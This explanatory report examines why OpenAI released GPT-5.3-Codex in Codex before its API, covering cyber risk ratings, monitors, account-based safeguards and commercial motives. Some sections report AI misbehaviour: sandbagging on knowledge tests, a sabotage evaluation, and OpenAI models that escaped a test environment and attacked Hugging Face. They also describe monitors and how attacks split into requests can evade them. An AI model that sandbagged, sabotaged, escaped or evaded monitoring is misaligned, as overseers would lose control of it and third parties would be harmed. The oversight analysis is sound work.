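| Early March | More than 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex | OpenAI |
| 16 July | More than 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 字母榜 |
| About 21 August | 20 million | Probably Codex and ChatGPT Work | 虎嗅 |
| Late September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | IT之家 |
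| Mid-October | More than 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 机器之心 |

Codex grew from about 0.6 million users to 5 million in the five months to June. The later figures are not directly comparable. The 40 million includes people who use ChatGPT Work, for example to tidy a spreadsheet, but never open Codex, and OpenAI has not said how many of them there are.

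## The safety reason: cyber risk and controls tied to user accounts

The only reason OpenAI gave for keeping GPT-5.3-Codex out of the API was that it wanted to enable access "safely". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes the cyberattacks the company was worried about and the controls it had built against them. Several of those controls depend on knowing which account a request comes from. OpenAI came close to explaining the API decision in the report when it wrote that "users will need to be logged in" to use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

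### Why OpenAI rated the model High

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models and deciding which safeguards they need. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. It could do this by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting serious software flaws. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to get this rating and the first the company had trained directly to find software vulnerabilities.

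OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or stay hidden. It uses one test for each skill.

The test for finding flaws is a set of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or server and retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex. But in its launch announcement, OpenAI reported a clear improvement in capture-the-flag scores, from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex to 77.6% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The announcement doesn't limit those scores to professional-level challenges, so they may come from a different set.

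CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, uses known flaws in real web applications. The model gets a general description of its goal but no hint about the flaw and no access to the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102.

The big change was on the Cyber Range, where a model has to plan and complete an attack in a simulated computer network. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios (80%) and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight (53%), though the newer model failed one that the older model had passed. A model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario, so the results measure its best performance, not its reliability.

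GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency. OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds, but if CVE-Bench was the deciding test, GPT-5.2-Codex may have narrowly missed the High rating.

OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient to show that a model has High capability, because the tests are limited. The imitation networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond, and they contain less of the clutter that makes a real network hard to search. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. OpenAI called the rating precautionary because it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could no longer rule it out.

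Outside testing gave OpenAI some reason for doubt. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints and recover from setbacks. The model solved none of the challenges. This is strong evidence that it could not run a whole attack by itself, but weaker evidence about its ability to find individual flaws.

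Irregular's other results were mixed, as the table shows. GPT-5.2, a general model, did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in all three categories, but Irregular ran it in a different harness, which may have helped.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range (OpenAI) | 80% | 53% | 47% |
| CVE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | 90% | 87% | Not given |
| Network attacks (Irregular) | 86% | 68% | 100% |
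| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection (Irregular) | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 0% | Not given | Not given |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had more worrying results. Its experts used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open- and closed-source software, and the model was still finding new things after tens of hours and 50 million tokens. Overall, the evidence is a stronger reason for caution about the model's ability to find flaws than for fear of fully automated attacks.

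### The safeguards, from refusal to identity checks

Defenders and attackers use much of the same knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning to break into it. Because the wording alone often doesn't show the requester's purpose, OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three groups. Low-risk dual-use requests are for ordinary or educational security work. High-risk dual-use requests involve advanced but non-destructive techniques, such as large-scale scanning of systems. Harmful actions include stealing credentials or damaging someone else's system.

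As a first safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions and to help freely with low-risk work. For high-risk dual-use requests, the model is supposed to help as far as it can while leaving out the most dangerous information.

A topic classifier, which is a small, fast model, then checks whether a message relates to cybersecurity. OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such messages, whether from users or the model. A request to change the colour of a button, for example, should not be checked further.

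Messages that the classifier flags go to a reasoning monitor, a second model that sorts them into OpenAI's groups. If the programmer from the earlier example asks Codex to check the login page for weaknesses, the classifier should flag the request for its topic, and the monitor should then rate it low-risk. The monitor might get this wrong, because thoroughly checking a login page looks a lot like preparing to attack one.

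When the monitoring system detects high-risk activity, OpenAI can reroute the user to GPT-5.2. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide for Codex users, explained that the checks at first applied to whole accounts. A flagged user could lose GPT-5.3-Codex for all their work, including tasks unrelated to security, and had to join Trusted Access for Cyber to get it back. OpenAI planned to switch to checking single requests in most cases. It expected rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". At first, users saw a notice of rerouting only in a test version of the command-line tool.

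It is unclear how much protection rerouting gave. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as less capable in cybersecurity, and it scored lower on the Cyber Range. But its 47% score counts as failures four scenarios for which OpenAI listed no result. On the other 11, GPT-5.2 passed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. Irregular found no advantage for the newer model, although the different harnesses make that comparison uncertain.

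OpenAI also keeps a record of each account's behaviour. Flagged sessions can add strikes, and human experts review some of the more serious cases. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account. It tracks accounts this way to catch people who split an attack into small requests that look harmless on their own, although it acknowledged that this tactic was still poorly understood.

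The last safeguard is Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI launched on the same day as the model. Users can verify their identity on a website, and companies can request access for a whole team through their OpenAI representative. But anyone logged in had the model's full cyber abilities by default, and OpenAI required identity checks only from those who often used the high-risk ones. Verified users are still monitored and can lose access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also invited security researchers to apply for a separate programme with more permissive models.

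### One API key, many people

A ChatGPT login usually belongs to one person, while a single API key can cover thousands. Some of the safeguards work equally well either way because they check only the text. The effects of a shared key listed in the table are inferred from the safeguards' design, not reported by OpenAI.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on the account? | Effect of many people sharing one API key |
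|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | No | None |
| Topic classifier | No | None |
| Reasoning monitor | No | It can still judge each message, but may not know which messages come from the same person |
| Rerouting | At first, yes | One person's requests could cost everyone the better model |
| Strikes | Yes | Strikes earned by different people count against one company |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Yes | OpenAI can check the company, but that doesn't identify its users |

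OpenAI's answer for the API release was the safety identifier, which would let it act against one person without harming the customer's other users. The code editor company in the earlier example might give each subscriber a different identifier. If one subscriber then tried to use the editor's agent to attack a bank, OpenAI could use the identifier to cut off only that subscriber.

Using the identifier is optional, but OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation that doesn't send identifiers, according to *Cybersecurity checks*, its API documentation as of November 2026. If the organisation does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Customers can appeal if they don't want to wait out the seven-day restriction.

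A safety identifier is still weaker than an OpenAI login. The customer company creates the identifier, so OpenAI has to rely on the company to give each person only one and keep it the same. Someone who loses access could open a new account with the company and get a new identifier. Banned users may also return to OpenAI's own service under other names, but OpenAI at least controls the sign-up there.

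It is an inference that OpenAI delayed the API because it still had to adapt these controls. The login requirement and the plan for safety identifiers are consistent with it, as is a later warning from OpenAI. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive security model, it warned of possible limits on third-party platforms, where it can see less of who is using the model and why. A shared API key creates the same problem, though OpenAI's warning was about GPT-5.4-Cyber, not GPT-5.3-Codex.

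The timing is harder to explain. Around 12 February, a user on OpenAI's developer forum quoted a passage from the company's rules for GPT-5.3-Codex in the API, including the error code customers would get if OpenAI suspended their access. OpenAI had therefore worked out at least part of its API policy about 12 days before it opened API access to the model. It may have spent those days testing and adjusting the system, or waiting for something unrelated to safety.

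The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI kept out individual developers. A programmer with one API key is about as easy to identify as a ChatGPT subscriber, since both have an account and pay a bill. OpenAI could have opened the API to individual developers first, or let them use their keys in Codex, where OpenAI also supplies the harness. It would have needed a way to tell them apart from companies with many users, because an API key doesn't show how many people send requests through it.

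On launch day, Goldman (2026) suggested another safety concern in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, which was that full API access would let people automate the model at scale. Even an individual could do far more through the API, because a subscriber soon reaches a usage limit while an API customer can keep paying for more. This was Goldman's interpretation, and OpenAI did not give scale as its reason.

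### How often the monitor was wrong

Account-level penalties cause more trouble when the monitor makes many mistakes. OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on a set of difficult examples that experts had labelled by hand. Its precision on user messages was 37.1%, meaning that about 63% of the messages it flagged were not high-risk or harmful. On the model's own responses, precision was 24.1%, so about 76% of the flags were false.

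OpenAI accepted these errors in exchange for higher recall, the share of dangerous messages that the monitor catches. Recall was 77.8% for user messages, so the 371 correct flags imply that there were about 477 dangerous messages and that the monitor missed around 106. Recall was 88.8% for the model's responses. Before the launch, testers also found weaknesses in the monitor, which OpenAI decided to fix over time instead of postponing the release.

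OpenAI built the test from cases an earlier version of the monitor had missed and from requests on the border between low and high risk, so these figures don't show how often the monitor was wrong in ordinary use. Most people's coding is far from that border, and the topic classifier should filter out most of it before it reaches the monitor.

That doesn't mean precision was higher in ordinary use, because precision depends on how rare real threats are. If 100 of a million messages were dangerous, a monitor that caught 78 of them and flagged one harmless message in 1,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only 7% of its flags would be correct. If it flagged one harmless message in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms, and 89% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to work out which case is closer to the truth.

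Even a low rate of false alarms could be serious for a company whose users share one API key. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one harmless user in 1,000 looks suspicious enough each week for OpenAI to restrict the account. In Codex, only that person would lose access to the model. A company with 5,000 API users would have about five such people a week, and less than a 1% chance of a week with none. If it didn't send safety identifiers, any one of them could get all 5,000 users cut off. This is probably the best argument for sorting out the identifiers before opening the API, since they would protect API customers from OpenAI's safeguards as much as they would protect the public from attackers.

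### Copilot, the previous model and the defenders

Copilot users, who sign in with GitHub, began to get GPT-5.3-Codex just four days after the launch, so an OpenAI login can't have been essential for safe access. But GitHub offered the model only to paying customers, and a large company that knows its subscribers may be able to investigate misuse better than an unknown start-up can. It is not known whether GitHub sent OpenAI safety identifiers or agreed to special checks. Safety could still explain the limited launch if OpenAI started with partners it trusted.

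The High cybersecurity rating can't be the whole explanation for keeping GPT-5.3-Codex out of the API, because OpenAI was already delaying API access, and citing safety, before any model had that rating. In December it held back the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which did not reach High in cybersecurity, and said it was working towards "safely enabling access". OpenAI also said then that it was planning its releases with stronger future models in mind, so it may have been practising on a less dangerous model. A High rating doesn't in itself keep a model out of the API either, since OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.2 there with a High rating for biological risk.

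The restriction also affected people who protect computer systems. A security company that wanted to build GPT-5.3-Codex into a tool for checking its customers' code had to wait like everyone else, unless it had a special arrangement. Inside Codex, security professionals were among the people most likely to trigger the monitor. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the programme that such restrictions had "created friction for good-faith work".

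OpenAI responded with Trusted Access for Cyber and $10 million in API credits for teams that find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Identity checks could help a researcher working in Codex, but not a company that needed the API. The credits generally couldn't be spent on GPT-5.3-Codex until 24 February.

OpenAI also expected other companies to soon offer many models with similar cyber abilities, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. If so, a delay of a few weeks could give defenders only a short head start, and they would need access to the model before attackers had something comparable to benefit from it. This makes the wait for the API harder to justify for security companies than for most other customers.

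### The Midas Project's complaint

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore possibly the law. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that fines could run into millions of dollars.

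The complaint was about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project argued that the High cyber rating required safeguards against this and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that the framework requires them only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

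The dispute was partly about the framework's wording. OpenAI had admitted on launch day that the text was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating, and it promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't think the text was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified unclear rules before the release.

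OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of the models its staff used wasn't a full safeguard. The system reviewed activity only after it had happened, so it couldn't stop a model from doing harm. If the framework did require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, this monitoring would not have met the requirement.

OpenAI's claim about autonomy was also open to question, because the company had no reliable test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, along with the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Yet OpenAI's own launch announcement described GPT-5.3-Codex building games and apps "over the course of days", and the US government's testers had seen it make progress for tens of hours. This doesn't prove that the model could have carried out a long act of sabotage undetected. In the games, for instance, it received repeated generic prompts.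 But OpenAI had weak grounds for saying that the model lacked this ability.

There was less evidence that the model was inclined to do this. It scored 0.88 out of 1.00 when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told it to sabotage another model in a simple simulation. GPT-5.2-Codex had scored 0.66. Apollo also found that the new model rarely acted deceptively, though it sometimes did worse on purpose on knowledge tests. These results came from short tasks and didn't show whether the model could hide sabotage from people who were looking for it.

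Even if the Midas Project was right, its complaint doesn't explain the API delay. The missing safeguards were for models running inside OpenAI, where staff were already using GPT-5.3-Codex, and delaying the API did nothing to reduce the risk from that internal use. The complaint does make OpenAI's general appeals to caution harder to trust, because the company interpreted its own rules in the less demanding way.

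The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation in February. The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that OpenAI could no longer defend itself by citing its models' lack of autonomy. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the group separately accused OpenAI of violating the same law by failing to publish promised risk assessments for its newer Astra models.

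California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company had found. The July attack involved later models, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its rules with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What OpenAI later built for API customers

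On 23 June, four months after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the API, OpenAI added a safety dashboard that shows customers which requests it has blocked, sorted by safety identifier, according to its API changelog. The code editor company could now see whether its blocked requests came from one persistent user or from many people with harmless questions. OpenAI evidently hadn't considered the dashboard necessary for safe access, since it had released the model in the API without it.

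On 7 August OpenAI introduced two levels of API access for approved defenders, under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for work like reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber, and requires a separate approval. Defenders can use these models to test whether a flaw is exploitable or to stage an authorised attack on their own systems.

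Daybreak deals with the shared-key problem by approving a particular organisation and project. Approval doesn't carry over to other projects, and knowing a restricted model's name isn't enough to use it. Customers under a zero-data-retention agreement, whose requests OpenAI doesn't store, face an additional check that may block individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of a response.

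The strictest controls apply to GPT‑6 Cyber, which OpenAI released through Daybreak on 5 November, according to its announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. Before sending a request, customers must set up an approved project and list the internet addresses from which they will use the model.

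## The commercial and technical reasons

OpenAI gave no commercial reason for keeping GPT-5.3-Codex out of the API, and mentioned only safety when it announced the model. The evidence for any other motive is circumstantial. It comes from the state of the market in February, interviews with the people who run Codex, and the way OpenAI charges for its models. Even if OpenAI gained commercially from the restriction, that doesn't show it imposed the restriction for that reason.

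### Competition with Claude Code

OpenAI was behind in coding agents when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic announced that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue (recent income projected over a full year) in November 2025, six months after its public release. On 12 February, one week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, Anthropic (2026) put the figure above $2.5 billion, more than double what it had been at the start of the year. The number of weekly users had also doubled.

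Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* describes a January dinner for about 20 founders at which nearly all the programmers said they used Claude Code every day. A month earlier, the writer thought, the room would have been split between Codex, Claude Code and GPT-5.1 in Cursor. One dinner is weak evidence, but later reporting supports it. Bratton's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* reports that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often from GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Both products offer OpenAI's models, so OpenAI was probably losing some of the programmers who used its models through other companies, as well as some of its own users.

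Releasing a model only in Codex gives people who use OpenAI's models in other tools a reason to try Codex. Someone who had been using GPT-5.1 in Cursor, for example, had to open OpenAI's product to try GPT-5.3-Codex. Cursor later reported that the model led Terminal-Bench "by a wide margin" and matched Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's new model, on Cursor's own tests. Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) found it faster and much better at everyday jobs than earlier Codex models, some of which had regularly failed at basic Git operations. But the reviewer still found Claude easier to use and thought OpenAI had a large gap to close on the product side. If the product was the weak point, OpenAI had good reason to want more people using it.

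OpenAI's leaders have been fairly open about the rivalry. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Every in February that Claude Code and Cursor had been first to market because OpenAI's models weren't yet reliable enough for long tasks. Asked about the Super Bowl advert, he said that launching the app on Monday and the model on Thursday had made it "very visible that we're here to put incredible experiences out there". In July OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had been trying to catch up in coding, Quartz (2026) reported. These remarks show that OpenAI was promoting Codex hard that week, but they don't show that withholding API access was part of the campaign.

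Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day weakens this explanation. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* says the model was available immediately in the company's own products, in its API and on all the major cloud platforms. Anthropic had also seen improved cybersecurity abilities in its model and had built six new methods for detecting misuse, but it opened the API anyway. So on 6 February a start-up choosing a model for its coding product could buy API access to Opus 4.6 but not to GPT-5.3-Codex.

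OpenAI would have had a strong offer for that start-up. It later charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, against Anthropic's $5 and $25 for Opus. Cursor put the cost at about a third of Opus's, probably because agents read far more text than they write. For 19 days, OpenAI withheld a cheaper rival to Opus from most of the companies that might have switched to it. On launch day, Goldman saw the restriction as a disadvantage in the coding race that OpenAI was accepting because of the model's risks.

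GitHub's early access also counts against the competitive explanation. Copilot, one of the best-known alternatives to Codex, got the model after four days. A company trying to use exclusivity against its competitors would more likely have given the small start-ups access first and made GitHub wait.

### Dealing with programmers directly

A programmer who uses an OpenAI model in Cursor is Cursor's customer and can choose Anthropic's models from the same menu. If the programmer switches to one of those, OpenAI loses the income and may never learn why. In Codex, OpenAI gets the subscription and the feedback, and the menu lists only its own models unless the user makes some effort to add others.

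In *How will OpenAI compete?*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in February that OpenAI had no clear competitive lead and no unique technology or product. On that view, its models are fairly easy to replace, and a direct relationship with users is one of the few things that might protect the company. Evans was writing about OpenAI as a whole, not about the API delay.

Feedback helps OpenAI improve the next model. Interconnects named usage data as one of Anthropic's advantages from having the more popular agent. OpenAI's launch announcement gives an example of how such data can be used. During pre-release testing, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn than earlier models. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, pleased and displeased replies, and signs of progress, then ran them over all the session logs from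 the test. Users turned out to be happier, and the agent asked them fewer questions.

Sottiaux also told Every that users had complained that Codex forgot too much when it shortened a long conversation. So the team trained the model to do the shortening itself, which also simplified the harness. A company that sells only a model might hear the same complaint without knowing whether its model or a customer's software was at fault.

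Whether OpenAI can use Codex sessions in this way depends on its data terms. It has generally reserved the right to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and by default has not trained on data from business plans or the API. If Codex followed the same rules in February, a session on the Plus plan was more useful to OpenAI for training than the same session through Cursor, but a session on an Enterprise plan was not. The logs in the launch announcement came from a test, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI did with paying customers' work.

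One good objection is that 19 days is a short time to win anyone's loyalty, particularly when programmers change tools as quickly as the guests at Every's dinner did. Taylor said in July that people who had gone "deep on Claude Code" were looking for an alternative because of the bills. They would presumably leave another agent for the same reason.

The other objection is that OpenAI soon encouraged people to use their subscriptions outside its own software. On 30 March, Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote that people should be able to use Codex and their ChatGPT subscription "wherever they like", including in JetBrains' and Apple's programming tools and in the independent agents OpenCode and Pi, as Willison reported. This fits a plan to keep people as subscribers better than a plan to keep them inside the Codex app, since someone who signs in to OpenCode with a ChatGPT account still pays OpenAI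 directly. OpenAI's competitive interest may have been in selling subscriptions all along, with the app as one way to do so.

### What a large job costs

A subscription is also much cheaper than the API for heavy Codex users. The racing game that OpenAI showed at the launch of the Mac app took more than 7 million tokens. The table applies OpenAI's listed API prices for GPT-5.3-Codex to a job of that size, assuming that 90% of the tokens are cached input, 8% are new input and 2% are output.

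| Type of token | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 6,300,000 | $0.175 | $1.10 |
| New input | 560,000 | $1.75 | $0.98 |
| Output | 140,000 | $14.00 | $1.96 |
| Total | 7,000,000 | | $4.04 |

Five such jobs would cost about $20, as much as a month of ChatGPT Plus. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of tokens. If only half of the tokens were cached instead of 90%, and the output stayed the same, each job would cost $8.45 and the programmer would reach $20 during the third.

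API prices include whatever margin OpenAI makes, which it doesn't publish, so a subscriber who runs six of these jobs isn't necessarily losing OpenAI money. Many subscribers use far less than they pay for, but some use a great deal. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset*, the forum thread about the model's withdrawal in June, one user complained, "I could use 5.3 all day", and said that its replacements used up the allowance in under two hours.

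A company like Cursor is in an uncomfortable position because it buys tokens from OpenAI at API prices while competing with OpenAI's flat-rate product. But it was in the same position before 5 February and after 24 February. The price difference gives programmers a reason to choose Codex whether or not the model is also in the API, so it can't explain why OpenAI delayed API access.

The delay probably cost OpenAI money in the short run, since existing subscribers paid nothing extra for the new model. AI Magazine's *Inside OpenAI's Pivot from Chat to Enterprise Software* says the $20 subscriptions bring in too little to make the company profitable and contrasts them with business subscriptions, 88% of which customers renew each year. If OpenAI had a commercial motive, it must have been to gain customers who would stay and perhaps persuade their employers to subscribe.

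The two ways of charging also give OpenAI different reasons to care about efficiency. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex needed fewer tokens than any earlier model to reach its coding scores. Its API price per token was the same as GPT-5.2-Codex's, so using fewer tokens lowered the customer's bill. With a subscription, OpenAI keeps the saving unless it passes it on through higher limits. Sottiaux told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026) that the efficiency of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had let OpenAI "pack a lot more in the same subscriptions". OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to move its subscribers to the new model quickly, but this didn't require anyone else to wait.

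### A model trained for one harness

OpenAI might also have started with Codex because the model worked best there. Sottiaux and the designer Ed Bayes told Software Engineering Daily that OpenAI develops its Codex models and harness together. Sottiaux described GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 that was better suited to that harness. Bayes was excited to do more than build a model that people use through an API and that "shows up elsewhere".

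OpenAI engineer Gabriel Chua said in February that the harness is already in place when the models learn to use tools, shorten conversations and check their work. Willison (2026) called this the first such acknowledgement he had seen from inside the company, although Sottiaux had talked in the podcast a few weeks earlier about training the models and harness together. Sottiaux told the software company LinearB in an interview that the advantage was being able to choose whether to fix a problem in the model or the harness.

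A model trained this way may do worse in another company's software. Kevin Ball, who interviewed Sottiaux and Bayes, said he always used the recommended Codex model in OpenAI's command-line tool, but that in Cursor the ordinary GPT-5.1 often worked better for him than the Codex version. This is one programmer's impression of an earlier model, but it shows the risk for OpenAI that people will try a new model in unfamiliar software and decide the model is bad.

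Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring, when users accused it of making Opus 4.6 worse. It eventually found three bugs that had affected nearly everyone who used Claude Code. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) concludes that "when the harness is part of the product, the model gets blamed". Anthropic could fix the bugs itself because they were in its own harness, but if they had been in a customer's software, it could only have asked the customer to fix them.

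OpenAI had some trouble of its own with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its engineers adapted the harness to the new model, and when users ran into strange behaviour, they found errors in how the harness presented the conversation to the model. They also found out why prompt caching was working less often than it should have. In the example above, a fall in caching from 90% to 50% more than doubles the price of the job. OpenAI bears most of that cost in Codex and can correct the fault itself, whereas API customers, who are billed by the token, would have paid for it themselves.

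Such faults were a sensible reason to test the model in Codex before thousands of other programs began using it. But OpenAI described them in the launch announcement, so it knew about them by 5 February, and they don't explain why it waited another 19 days.

The harness was also open source, and Sottiaux said some of the heaviest users inside OpenAI kept their own modified versions. OpenAI's *Unlocking the Codex harness* explains that outside partners had asked to build the harness into their products, and that the company developed a common interface, the App Server, which other programs can use to run it. A partner that adopted it would have had much the same fit between model and software as Codex itself. Cursor, which has its own agent, soon recommended GPT-5.3-Codex as "a strong default for most coding tasks", so the model can't have depended much on OpenAI's software.

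OpenAI also withheld the model from people who used Codex with an API key, which is the strongest evidence against this explanation. These users had the same program, tools and instructions as subscribers. If fit had been the main concern, OpenAI could have given them the model on the first day and asked only the makers of other harnesses to wait.

### Computing capacity

Every request needs time on expensive chips, and OpenAI has a limited number of them. In its own product, it can decide how much each person uses. It can lower the five-hour allowance, queue users or postpone a feature, and subscribers will complain but most will keep using the product. API customers have built their own products on the service and expect it to keep working. Their demand is also harder to predict, because a single company may switch thousands of users to a new model in an afternoon.

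Speed matters more for agents than for chat. If overloaded servers add half a second to each call in a 200-call task, the user waits an extra 100 seconds. The release of GPT-5.2 in December was more successful than OpenAI expected, and Sottiaux said some of his team stayed up all night moving computing power around to keep the service running and fast enough.

Demand kept growing after that. When OpenAI launched the Mac app, it said overall Codex usage had doubled since mid-December. Three days later, in its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex, it said the model itself was helping to add and remove groups of chips as traffic surged. The Super Bowl advert then put the system under heavy load. By late April, Kan and colleagues were describing a "Great GPU Shortage" across the industry, but this was two months after the API release.

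However, OpenAI acted that week as if it had capacity to spare. It doubled the limits on its paid plans, let free users into Codex and bought one of the most expensive advertising slots in the world. It could also have opened the API with low limits on requests and tokens per minute, which it can set separately for each model, or rationed access by charging more. Kan and colleagues report that OpenAI sells faster, more reliable API service at 2.5 times the normal price.

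A week later, OpenAI cited limited data-centre capacity as a reason for restricting Codex-Spark, but it gave no such reason for GPT-5.3-Codex's absence from the API. OpenAI may have found it less embarrassing to admit a shortage of Codex-Spark's Cerebras chips, which it had only just begun to use, than a shortage of its ordinary ones. The difference is still evidence against capacity being the main reason.

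A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. OpenAI may have had enough computing power for a Codex campaign or an immediate API release, but not comfortably for both. In that case, OpenAI partly caused the shortage itself, since it had just doubled the limits for subscribers. The shortage would have forced it to make some customers wait, and competition with Claude Code would explain why it chose API customers.

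OpenAI has since made its subscriptions work more like the API. By late 2026 its *Codex rate card* combined five-hour and weekly limits with credits priced by the token, and the company could cut the price of credits for one model without changing anyone's included allowance. These controls let it slow demand in its own product very precisely. They could make API delays more or less likely, depending on how much capacity is left for everyone else.

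### What to expect from later releases

These explanations lead to different expectations about the release gap, which is the number of days between a model's arrival in Codex and its general release in the API. The table shows what OpenAI would probably do if each reason were the main one, with cyber risk included for comparison.

| Main reason | Models with the longest gap | What would shorten the gap |
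|---|---|---|
| Competition | Those that clearly beat what rivals offer for coding | A secure lead for Codex, or pressure from rivals in the API market |
| Direct customers | Any model that could attract new subscribers | Evidence that people don't stay after the gap ends |
| Fit with the harness | Models trained specially for Codex | General models, or wider use of OpenAI's harness |
| Computing capacity | Large models released when demand is high | New data centres, or smaller and more efficient models |
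| Cyber risk | Models with a High cyber rating or above | Working controls for API customers' individual users |

OpenAI's treatment of partners is a second clue to its reasons. If it mainly wanted to beat other coding products or win their customers, it would probably make Copilot and Cursor wait along with everyone else, or at least long enough for people to notice. If it was short of capacity or worried about safety, it could still let in a few partners whose demand it could agree in advance or whom it trusted to investigate misuse. GitHub's early access is therefore stronger evidence for capacity and safety than for the two commercial reasons, but it doesn't help decide between capacity and safety.

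OpenAI's treatment of people who use Codex with an API key is another test of its motives. They already use the harness, so fit is no reason to exclude them, and they are probably too few to strain OpenAI's capacity. A company that wants more subscribers has an obvious reason to exclude them, because they can get the model at once by buying a plan. If OpenAI kept making them wait even for models with no High cyber rating, that would be some of the better evidence for a commercial motive, although OpenAI might just have found it simpler to apply one rule to every API key.

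GPT-5.3-Codex alone can't show which reasons explain the Codex-only launch, because it meets nearly every condition in the table. It was a strong coding model trained for Codex, released while demand was growing rapidly, and rated High for cybersecurity. A general model not trained for the harness would be more informative, as would a coding model that OpenAI considered harmless, or one rated High that was available in the API on its release day.

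## How the delay compares with OpenAI's other releases

OpenAI's other releases include all three of these more informative cases. Between September 2025 and January 2026, it delayed API access to three coding models that it rated below High for cybersecurity. In March 2026, it released GPT-5.4, a general model that it rated High, in Codex and the API on the same day.

The table lists the gap between each model's Codex and API releases. The API dates up to August come from OpenAI's API changelog, and the Codex dates come from launch announcements and the Codex changelog. Models released before GPT-5.3-Codex count as below High in cybersecurity because OpenAI described that launch as the first it had treated as High.

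| Model | In Codex | In the API | Gap in days | Cyber rating | OpenAI's reason for the gap |
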